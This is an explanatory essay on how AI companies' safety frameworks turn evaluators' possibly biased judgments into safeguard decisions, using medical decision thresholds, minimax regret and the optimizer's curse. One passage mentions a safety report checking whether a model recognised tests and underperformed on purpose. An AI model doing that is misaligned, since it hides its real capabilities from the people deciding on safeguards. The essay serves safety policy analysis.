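# AI safety thresholds that still work when evaluators' judgments are biased

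## How safety frameworks turn evaluators' judgments into decisions

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out, ahead of time, which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September. METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by the time Anthropic released the May 2025 version of its policy.

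The core of these documents is a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will put certain safeguards in place. The safeguards are tighter security, to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and measures against misuse, such as filters that stop dangerous requests. The dangerous ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold.

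Whether a model has the ability is a question of fact, but nobody can measure it directly. People infer the answer from tests that each cover part of the question and from specialists' interpretations of the results. An evaluator is any person, team or AI grader whose judgment of a model's capability or risk informs the decision. If evaluators tend to underestimate danger, a company can do exactly what it promised and still release a dangerous model without the safeguards.

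### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the wording leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each have two such thresholds.

| Threshold | A model crosses it if it can | Words that need judgment |
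|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | "significantly help"; "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of new weapons | "functionally substitute"; "primary barrier" |
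| OpenAI, High | help novices create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, Critical | let an expert develop a new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human involved | "highly dangerous"; "comparable to" |

Anthropic doesn't define "significantly help" with a number, so evaluators can disagree about whether a model does it. Suppose a model raises a determined graduate's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million. One evaluator might call that significant because the chance tripled, while another might call it negligible because the chance rose by only two in a million. OpenAI's wording has the same gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of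 them.

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and footnotes now define several of the terms. The team using the model has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes, and would otherwise need to recruit from a pool of specialists that perhaps numbers in the hundreds. The weapon could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse, and the model's help is compared with what the team could do in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These definitions don't settle when a model that does most of a specialist's work, but does the rest badly, has become a functional substitute for one.

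Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, rests on "critical capability levels". To define each level, the company traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) give an idea of how much work goes into one finding. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers, in order, threat modelling, separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels, outside testing, and whether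 the model recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose.

Part of this is no longer voluntary in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice commit to defining risk tiers by model capabilities and to leaving a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI has written a separate document for its duties under the Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relies on legal limits on computing power that the Preparedness Framework does not use.

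### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI gives the most detail on how it gets from evidence to a decision. Staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the capability threshold. They try to bring out the model's full ability (known as elicitation) by testing a version that rarely refuses and giving it the best available tools. If the results are unclear, they can order a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or running a laboratory study. The results go into a report for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence.

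OpenAI writes that the finding "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That judgment includes how far the committee trusts the tests, so no score determines the finding on its own. Evaluators therefore make at least three judgments: whether the elicitation was good enough, what a score means for a real attacker, and whether the result fits the wording of the threshold.

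OpenAI's assessment of its 2026 model Astra is an example of this process. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had placed earlier models one level down, at High. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments together that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra.

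OpenAI acted on this before it had found that the threshold was crossed. It began to require its strictest security for all work involving Astra because the model "may" have reached the level, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Many Astra workloads stopped until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, citing a recent security incident involving its systems and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a second reason. On 1 September, after further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

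The two findings came 25 days apart, so the stricter controls would have come that much later if OpenAI's rule had been to act only once its evaluators were convinced. OpenAI also had to interpret the "then" part of its promise. For a Critical model, the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company halted part of the work and let the part that met its new security requirements continue. OpenAI again had to judge for itself whether those requirements counted as specifying adequate safeguards. It announced at the same time that it would revise the framework.

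Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. The first version of its policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations named in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, reasoning that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger too early. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The argument for flexibility is fair, since tests become outdated within months, but the decision now depends more on people's overall impressions. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

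### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company could also estimate directly how much danger a model adds, instead of judging its capabilities. A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which somebody must act. Such limits are common in other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule that an aircraft failure which prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a given kind of attack by more than a stated amount. Regulators also use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model; the EU sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve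 a closer look.

"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are preferable in principle, because society cares about harm and capability is only a proxy for it. Capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biology can allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. For now, though, the paper recommends that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. To do this, a company states how much risk is tolerable, models how a capability could lead to harm, and finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

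In an invented example, society will tolerate an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack with mass casualties, and analysts believe 50 groups attempt one each year. A model may then add at most 2 in 1,000,000 to each group's chance of success, since 50 × 0.000002 = 0.0001. The capability threshold should be set at the level of help that adds this much, which gives "significantly help" a numerical definition.

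The weakness of this method is that nobody knows whether the figure in the example is really 50. If it is 500, the tolerable amount of help falls to a tenth. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates poor because past incidents are few, the events are rare and extreme, and knowledge is split between companies, which know the models, and governments, which know the attackers. They consider capability tests far less uncertain. They therefore argue that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, including the decision about where to set a capability threshold. They would give the estimates more weight as the methods improve.

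Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit fixed in advance gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. The limit stops a company from looking at an estimate and then declaring it acceptable, but the company can still proceed if the estimate is low enough, and estimation is subjective enough that a low number can look credible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies use more assessors, including outside ones, and that different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that no one person controls the total.

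Splitting the task among assessors weakens their motive to skew the result, but it doesn't correct a bias they all share, and can make its effect worse. If an attack has five stages that must all succeed, and each assessor underestimates the probability of one stage by a fifth, the estimated probability of the whole attack is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about a third, of the true figure.

The warning also applies to capability thresholds. Test scores may be more reliable than risk estimates, but the finding that a model can "significantly help" an attacker is partly a risk estimate, and it also determines whether the company bears the cost of safeguards. The frameworks now also include explicit risk judgments without numbers. Google DeepMind allows the release of a model that has reached a critical level if the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level",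 which it does not define as a probability.

### Bias, noise and the two kinds of error

Evaluators can be wrong in different ways, which need different remedies. Suppose an evaluator judged forty models, and everyone later learned which were over the threshold. She had given twenty of the models a 10% probability of being over, and four of these (20%) were. She had given the other twenty a 30% probability, and twelve (60%) were.

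The evaluator has good discrimination, which is the ability to rank dangerous cases above harmless ones. The models that worried her more were over the threshold three times as often as the others. But she is poorly calibrated, because the probabilities she states are half the true frequency in both groups. An error that goes in the same direction each time, as hers does, is called a bias, or systematic miscalibration.

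If the company applies safeguards only when the stated probability reaches a cutoff of 50%, it never acts on this evaluator's reports and leaves sixteen dangerous models unguarded. Each is a missed crossing, a model over the threshold that the company treats as under it (a false negative). A calibrated colleague who was equally good at telling the models apart would have said 20% for the first group and 60% for the second. The company would then have guarded the second group, catching twelve of the sixteen dangerous models and raising eight false alarms, models under the threshold that it treats as over it (false positives). False alarms also cause problems, such as late releases and filters that get in the way of legitimate biologists. How many of them to accept to avoid one missed crossing is a question of values, and Koessler and colleagues list it among the trade-offs that anyone setting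 a risk threshold has to face.

Noise is random error that doesn't consistently push judgments in one direction. Suppose another evaluator says 40% on some days and 80% on others about models in the second group. He is right on average, but which models get safeguards depends on the day he judges them. Averaging many independent opinions reduces noise but not bias. If ten evaluators all state half the true probability, their average is also half the true probability.

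In the example, the company can easily correct for the evaluator's bias. Forty known outcomes show that she underestimates the danger by half, so the company can double her figures or act at 25% instead of 50%. AI companies have no such record, because they have judged few models against these thresholds, the catastrophes in question have mostly not happened, and a safeguard that works prevents anyone from seeing what the model would have done without it.

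Developers sometimes know the direction of the bias in evaluators' judgments. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, since users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities after release. Google DeepMind notes that other actors may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than the company put into testing for them. An evaluator who takes the test results at face value will therefore tend to underestimate the model's capabilities, by an amount that nobody has measured. Whoever writes the threshold has to find a rule that still triggers the safeguards in time when only the direction of the bias is known.

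## What a one-sided bias does to a threshold decision

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know whether the patient is ill. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable an illness must be before treating it does more good than harm. A company faces the same problem when it decides whether to put safeguards on a model that may be dangerous. We can use Pauker and Kassirer's rule to calculate what goes wrong when an evaluator habitually underestimates the probability that the model is dangerous.

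### Where the cutoff comes from

Let C be the cost of a false alarm, and let L be the cost of a missed crossing, which is the harm that safeguards would have prevented, less what they would have cost. If a model has probability p of being over the threshold, guarding it brings an expected loss of (1 − p)C, because the cost is a waste only if the model is harmless. Leaving it unguarded brings an expected loss of pL. The two losses are equal when

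p = C / (C + L).

We call this value t. The company should guard the model whenever p is above t. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm (L = 9C), t is 10%.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states the same rule in the form 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses biopsies as an example. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so believes missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

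Test results alone can't determine what t should be. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* makes this point about medicine, where researchers sometimes try to calculate the best threshold from patient data without considering how much harm each mistake does. For AI, these harms are hard to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies should base misuse thresholds on expected harm, but for biological weapons it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

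The threshold also depends on how well the safeguards work. In the example with L = 9C, safeguards that cost C prevent harm worth 10C. If they prevented only half as much, L would fall to 4C and t would rise to 20%. In a medical example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug that carries a 1% risk of a serious side effect and cuts heart attacks by a tenth is worth taking at a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it cut them by a fifth, it would be worth taking at 5%.

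Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule goes wrong if the same outcome affects both the probability and the costs. This could easily happen with AI, since some capability thresholds mention both the model's ability and the severity of the harm. An evaluator might lower p because she thinks an attack would do limited damage, and the company might then lower L for the same reason. It is safer to have evaluators judge only what the model can do and leave the severity to whoever sets L. Djulbegovic and colleagues also admit that few doctors use the rule, because the thresholds it gives often look implausibly far from normal practice.

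*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to the release of AI models and calculates how much testing it requires. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the harmful behaviour would appear in one test in a hundred, the regulator should allow the release only after at least 915 tests without seeing it. If it would appear in one test in ten thousand, the minimum rises to 92,097 tests.

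### A bias of known size

Bias is easier to work with in odds than in probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The company should guard a model when the odds that it is dangerous exceed C/L. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models an evaluator's bias as a fixed amount added to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by a constant.

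Suppose an evaluator always reports a third of the true odds. When she reports 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, the true odds are 3 to 19, or 13.6%. With t at 10%, the company should guard the model, but it won't if it uses her 5% without correcting it.

To correct for this, the company needs to know what she reports when the true probability is 10%. The true odds are then 1 to 9, so she reports 1 to 27, or 3.6%. If the company guards every model she rates above 3.6%, it makes the same decisions as it would with a calibrated evaluator who was equally good at telling models apart.

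If the company keeps the cutoff at 10%, her reports reach it only when the true probability is 25%, so every model with a true probability between 10% and 25% goes unguarded. In effect, the company treats a missed crossing as three times as bad as a false alarm, although it had decided on nine times. Someone reading the written policy would not see the difference.

More evaluators won't fix this if they all learned the job the same way. In one of Arbuzov's calculations, twelve evaluators have personal biases that correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces these biases only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts the random error to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel's verdicts would be almost as biased as a single person's but much more consistent, so the company might well trust them more than it should.

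An evaluator who underestimates danger can also keep the company from testing further. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to doctors who can order another test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of illness is below a lower threshold, test if it is between the lower and upper thresholds, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

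Suppose an AI company can run an extra study that catches 80% of dangerous models, wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones and costs almost nothing. With L = 9C, the study is worth running when the probability of danger is between 1.4% and 33%, so it is worth running on a model with a true probability of 3%. But the biased evaluator reports 1%, so the company skips the study and loses a chance to discover her error.

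### A bias of unknown size

Usually nobody knows the exact factor by which an evaluator's odds are too low. Suppose the company knows only that the factor is between 1 (no bias) and 3. If the evaluator reports 5%, the true probability could be anywhere from 5% to 13.6%, a range that includes t.

*Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment* (Manski, 2018) studies doctors in a similar position. A doctor may have a reliable risk estimate based on some facts about a patient, but know other facts that the estimate leaves out. She can then bound the patient's risk but not calculate it exactly. One way to choose a treatment is minimax regret, where the doctor picks the treatment whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been.

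If the true probability p is above t, leaving the model unguarded has an expected loss of pL, compared with (1 − p)C for guarding, so the regret is (C + L)(p − t). If p is below t, the regret of guarding is (C + L)(t − p). The largest regret is therefore at the highest possible p if the model is left unguarded, and at the lowest if it is guarded. The company should guard when the highest possible p is further above t than the lowest is below it, which is when the midpoint of the range is above t. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) derives the same condition for a choice between watching a patient and treating aggressively.

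Both the numbers and the application of the rule to AI evaluators are again only illustrative. At a report of 5%, the largest regret is 0.36C if the company leaves the model unguarded and 0.50C if it guards it. The midpoint of the possible true probabilities is 9.3%, so the company leaves the model unguarded. At a report of 6%, the true probability could be as high as 16.1% and the midpoint is 11%, so the company guards the model. The company switches to guarding at a report of about 5.4%, when the true probability could be as high as 14.6%.

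Minimax regret is less cautious than the maximin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case. If safeguards cost the same whether or not the model is dangerous, a company using maximin guards the model whenever the highest possible probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%, which again means a cutoff of 3.6%. Minimax regret leads to a higher cutoff because it also includes the cost of guarding a model when the evaluator was right.

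The cutoff depends heavily on the range the company starts with:

| Assumption about the evaluator's odds | Report above which the company guards (t = 10%) |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10% |
| Three times too low | 3.6% |
| One to three times too low, minimax regret | 5.4% |
| One to ten times too low, minimax regret | 2.1% |
| Too low by an unknown factor with no limit, minimax regret | Guards every model |

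The last row matters most when a company knows only the direction of the bias. If there is no limit on how much the evaluator underestimates, a report of 1% could mean a true probability of anything from 1% to 100%. The midpoint of that range is just over 50%, far above t, so a company using minimax regret would guard every model, whatever the evaluator reported. Her report can affect the decision only if the company also has a limit on the size of the bias.

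Someone has to choose that limit, and minimax regret provides no way to do it. Dominitz and Manski say that a list of possibilities should avoid both "incredible certitude", which assumes too much, and "nihilism", which ignores what people credibly know. They concede that this advice is too loose to apply, so they propose giving each possibility a weight between 0 and 1, its "degree of membership", and multiplying the regret by that weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1.

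Suppose the company in the example gives "no bias" a weight of 0.5 and "three times too low" a weight of 1, with the weights rising evenly in between. At a report of 5%, the largest weighted regret from guarding falls from 0.50C to 0.25C, while the largest from not guarding stays at 0.36C. A modest doubt that the evaluator is unbiased is therefore enough to reverse the decision, and the company now guards.

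A company willing to put probabilities on the size of the bias can use a simpler rule. Expected loss rises in proportion to p, so the company only has to take the weighted average of the possible true probabilities and compare it with t. If the bias is either absent or threefold, the company should guard at a report of 5% once it thinks the threefold bias is more than 58% likely. Minimax regret gives the same decisions as splitting belief equally between the two ends of the range. An equal split is a reasonable default when nobody can defend a different one, but Koessler and colleagues' warning about incentives applies here too, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to argue that its evaluators are close to unbiased.

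Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises the habit of reporting one exact figure when the evidence supports only a range. He thinks researchers do it because the public and the profession reward definite answers. A safety report has this fault if it states a 5% chance of danger when the evidence is compatible with 13.6%. The company most needs to know that t lies inside the range, and the single figure hides this.

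### When evaluators are worse than no evaluators

A biased evaluator can be worse than none at all, even if she ranks models well. Medical statisticians test for this with a measure called net benefit. It gives a prediction model credit for each sick patient it correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each healthy patient it wrongly flags:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and N the number of patients. The penalty t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, so at t = 10% nine false positives cancel one true positive. Statisticians compare the result with two policies that need no predictions, "treat everyone" and "treat no one".

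In an invented example with 100 AI models and t = 10%, forty models have a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, fifty have a 20% chance and ten have a 60% chance. The three groups contain 1, 10 and 6 dangerous models, exactly as these chances predict. A calibrated evaluator flags the 20% and 60% groups. An evaluator whose odds are three times too low reports 7.7% for the 20% group and flags only the ten models in the 60% group.

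| Policy | Dangerous models guarded | False alarms | Net benefit per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard all | 17 | 83 | 7.8 |
| Follow the calibrated evaluator | 16 | 44 | 11.1 |
| Follow the biased evaluator at face value | 6 | 4 | 5.6 |

A company would do better to guard every model than to rely on the biased evaluator, even though she ranks the three groups as well as the calibrated one does. If it looked only at her flags, it would think she was doing well, because six of the ten models she flags are dangerous.

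Hoessly (2026) gives an exact test for this in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. Predictions beat "treat no one" only if the rate of illness among the patients they flag is above the threshold t. They beat "treat everyone" only if the rate among the patients they leave untreated is below t. In the example, the biased evaluator leaves 90 models unguarded, and 11 of them (12.2%) are dangerous. That is above the 10% threshold, so the evaluator's judgments do not beat guarding every model.

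Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulations to study when miscalibration does this kind of damage. Each simulated patient had a single risk factor, which was higher on average in those who had the disease. They varied the size of this difference, so predictions ranged from barely better than chance to almost perfect. They also set the event rate (the share of patients who were sick) at 1%, 20% or 70%. Each combination had 500,000 patients, so luck hardly affected the results.

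Van Calster and Vickers knew every patient's true risk because they had generated the data, and they then distorted the predictions in a controlled way. They described the distortion with the equation

log-odds of the true risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk.

Perfect predictions have a = 0 and b = 1. When b = 1, the predictions are all too low if the intercept a is positive and all too high if it is negative. The evaluator whose odds are three times too low has a = 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), close to one of the values in the simulations. If the slope b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with low risks too low and high risks too high, and if it is above 1, they are not extreme enough.

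Van Calster and Vickers found that miscalibration reduced net benefit in every case. A model that underestimated risk could do worse than treating everyone when the threshold was below the event rate. A model that overestimated risk could do worse than treating no one when the threshold was above the event rate. Predictions that were too extreme could fail in both ways, while predictions that were not extreme enough never did worse than either policy. The loss was smaller when the model discriminated well and when the threshold was close to the event rate.

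Real medical models have failed in these ways. Van Calster and Vickers cite a Canadian model for prostate cancer that underestimated risk in a group of patients of whom 41% had the disease. At some thresholds below 41%, doctors would have done better to ignore the model and treat everyone as a likely case. A British version of the Framingham score for heart disease overestimated risk in a population where fewer than 9% developed the disease. At thresholds of about 20% and higher, using it was worse than treating no one.

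They also looked at a model that predicts whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer is benign. Its developers built it with data from 150 patients in Norway, and its predictions were too extreme for 315 patients in Indiana. At some thresholds the model did worse than a policy that treated all patients alike. This no longer happened after the researchers recalibrated the model on the Indiana data. Recalibration was enough because the model already ranked patients well enough and only its predicted probabilities needed correcting.

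For AI, the danger of underestimation depends on how t compares with the share of models that are over the threshold. A company that considers missed crossings very harmful will have a low t, and if its models keep getting more capable while the capability threshold stays fixed, the share that crosses will rise. Both make it more likely that the share exceeds t, in which case relying on an evaluator who underestimates risk can be worse than guarding every model. If the share is still below t, her underestimation causes misses, but relying on her can't be worse than guarding nothing, because the models she flags are even more dangerous than she says.

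### Few decisions and no event rate

The researchers in Indiana could correct the cancer model because they knew what had happened to 315 patients. AI companies lack such a record, so they can't calculate the event rate, the net benefit of their evaluators or the share of unguarded models that are dangerous.

A few more years of records wouldn't solve this. *External validation of clinical prediction models* used simulations to find how much data it takes to check a prediction model's calibration. Even 100 patients with the disease were often too few for a precise estimate of the average error. The 95% confidence interval was often more than 0.4 wide in log-odds, so its top end put the odds at least 1.5 times as high as its bottom end. No developer will soon have a record of 100 AI models known to have crossed a catastrophic-risk threshold.

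The rule for a single decision still works, because it uses only p, C and L for the model in question. But the company can no longer check whether its figure for p is biased. It has to argue for a limit on the bias from other evidence, such as how evaluators did on easier questions with known answers, and then choose a cutoff that works for any bias within that limit. Minimax regret suits such decisions better than a correction factor estimated from past cases.

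A company whose best estimate of p is above t has a reason to guard the model now, even if it has too little data for the evidence of danger to be statistically significant. It can collect more evidence with the safeguards in place. Vickers and colleagues give an everyday example of the same reasoning. If one bus usually takes 30 minutes and another 35, a person in a hurry should take the faster one, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Manski describes how medical research often waits for significance instead. Doctors keep the standard treatment unless a trial shows a significant difference, however the harms of the two possible mistakes compare.

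### How selection makes unbiased judgments lean one way

A company can end up with a biased figure even if none of its evaluators is biased. If it makes several estimates and acts on the most favourable one, the random error in that estimate is probably favourable too. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased.

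The effect can be large. When three options have equal value and the random errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is still too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader pointed out an error.

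Suppose three unbiased evaluators each make random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If a company acts on the lowest of their three estimates, its odds will typically be about 2.3 times too low. This error is somewhat smaller than the threefold bias in the earlier example, but it comes entirely from choosing the lowest estimate. Arbuzov's calculation for auctions implies that a company choosing among ten assessments would do worse. If one assessor were perfectly accurate and the other nine made random errors, the most reassuring assessment would be the accurate one only about once in 500 times.

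The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that if someone has to pick one of three options, the one with the highest estimate may still be the best bet, and the only mistake is to believe the estimate. A threshold decision is different because the company compares the estimate with a fixed cutoff, so an error in the estimate can change what the company does. Gelman's own work on the problem, published in 2007, dealt with long series of two-way choices and suggests a related mistake in adding up risk. The models a company releases without safeguards are disproportionately those whose danger it underestimated, so the sum of their estimated risks will tend to be too low.

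Repeated testing has the same effect. Suppose a model is right at the capability threshold and has a 50% chance of passing any one test, meaning that the test finds it under the threshold. If the company may run up to three independent tests and release the model after a single pass, the model has a 12.5% chance of failing all three and an 87.5% chance of being cleared for release. A more dangerous model with a 20% chance of passing each test would be cleared 49% of the time. These chances are lower if the tests tend to make the same mistakes, because a repeat test is then less likely to give a different result.

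Each of these tests could be fair, but the company reports a pass without saying how many attempts it took. Suppose harmless models pass a test 80% of the time and dangerous ones 20%, and the company initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. After one pass on a single test, that chance falls to 5.9%, below a threshold t of 10%. But if the company was willing to test up to three times, stopping at the first pass, a reported pass is much weaker evidence, and the chance of danger is still 11%. If the full record is two failures and one pass, the chance is 50%.

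Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. At each step, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions, tried them on a small set of questions, and kept the best version if that version scored higher than the current one. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on questions it hadn't used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

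Hu and Tang's systems overestimated their ability because they selected for high scores. Evaluators could make the same mistake if they tried many ways of eliciting a dangerous ability and reported the highest score on the same few questions. That would overstate the danger, which errs on the side of caution. A developer under pressure to release has more reason to select for low scores, by retesting after a high score and stopping after a low one.

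Two methods can reduce the error. Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards what seemed plausible before the tests, and pulling it further when the tests are noisier. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. This removed the bias on average, though individual estimates of the improvement were still off by about 6 points. A company could similarly fix the number of tests in advance, count every result and save some tests for a final check. If it changes the model after a failure, it should use new tests to check whether the change worked.

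## In which direction evaluators of AI err

The worked examples so far have assumed an evaluator who rates danger too low, but real evaluators of AI err in both directions, depending on what they are judging. People have often overestimated how much a model helps someone do a job, while models have mostly passed difficult tests sooner than people predicted. A company may need both kinds of judgment to apply a capability threshold, because it has to find out what the model can do and then what an attacker could do with it.

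### How much AI helps programmers

The clearest measurement comes from software, where researchers can time people at work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

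The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, although the researchers had described the study to them in detail and offered money for accurate forecasts.

The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI, so they could tell long tasks from short ones quite well. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and hours of using it barely changed their minds. Anyone who asks staff how much a model speeds them up, as Anthropic has done, could get answers with the same error.

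Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The projects were large and old, and the programmers knew them very well, which left AI less room to help. The models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date. Earlier experiments had found that AI saved time on simpler, artificial tasks. In one, programmers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. The contrast suggests that tests on simple, artificial tasks overstate how much AI helps with real work, though the studies also used different people and tools.

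METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because more programmers refused to take part when they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

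These were probably the tasks on which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Within a year, the main problem had changed from programmers overestimating how much AI helped to an experiment that probably underestimates it.

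Programmers' own estimates have kept rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that are quick with it but not worth much, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't really need.

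METR suspects that even the lower figures may be too high. Its own staff, many of whom know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. But nobody timed the respondents, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the size of any overestimate in 2026 is unknown.

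### What biology tests suggested and what happened in the laboratory

Thresholds for biological weapons depend on a similar estimate, which is how much a model improves what a novice can do, or "uplift". Uplift is large on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without access to language models on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to models made novices about four times as accurate. Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

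Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether help from AI models carries over to a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Only 5 of the 76 people with internet alone (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 4 of the 77 who also had models (5.2%).

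Most experts had expected a different result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast the result. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

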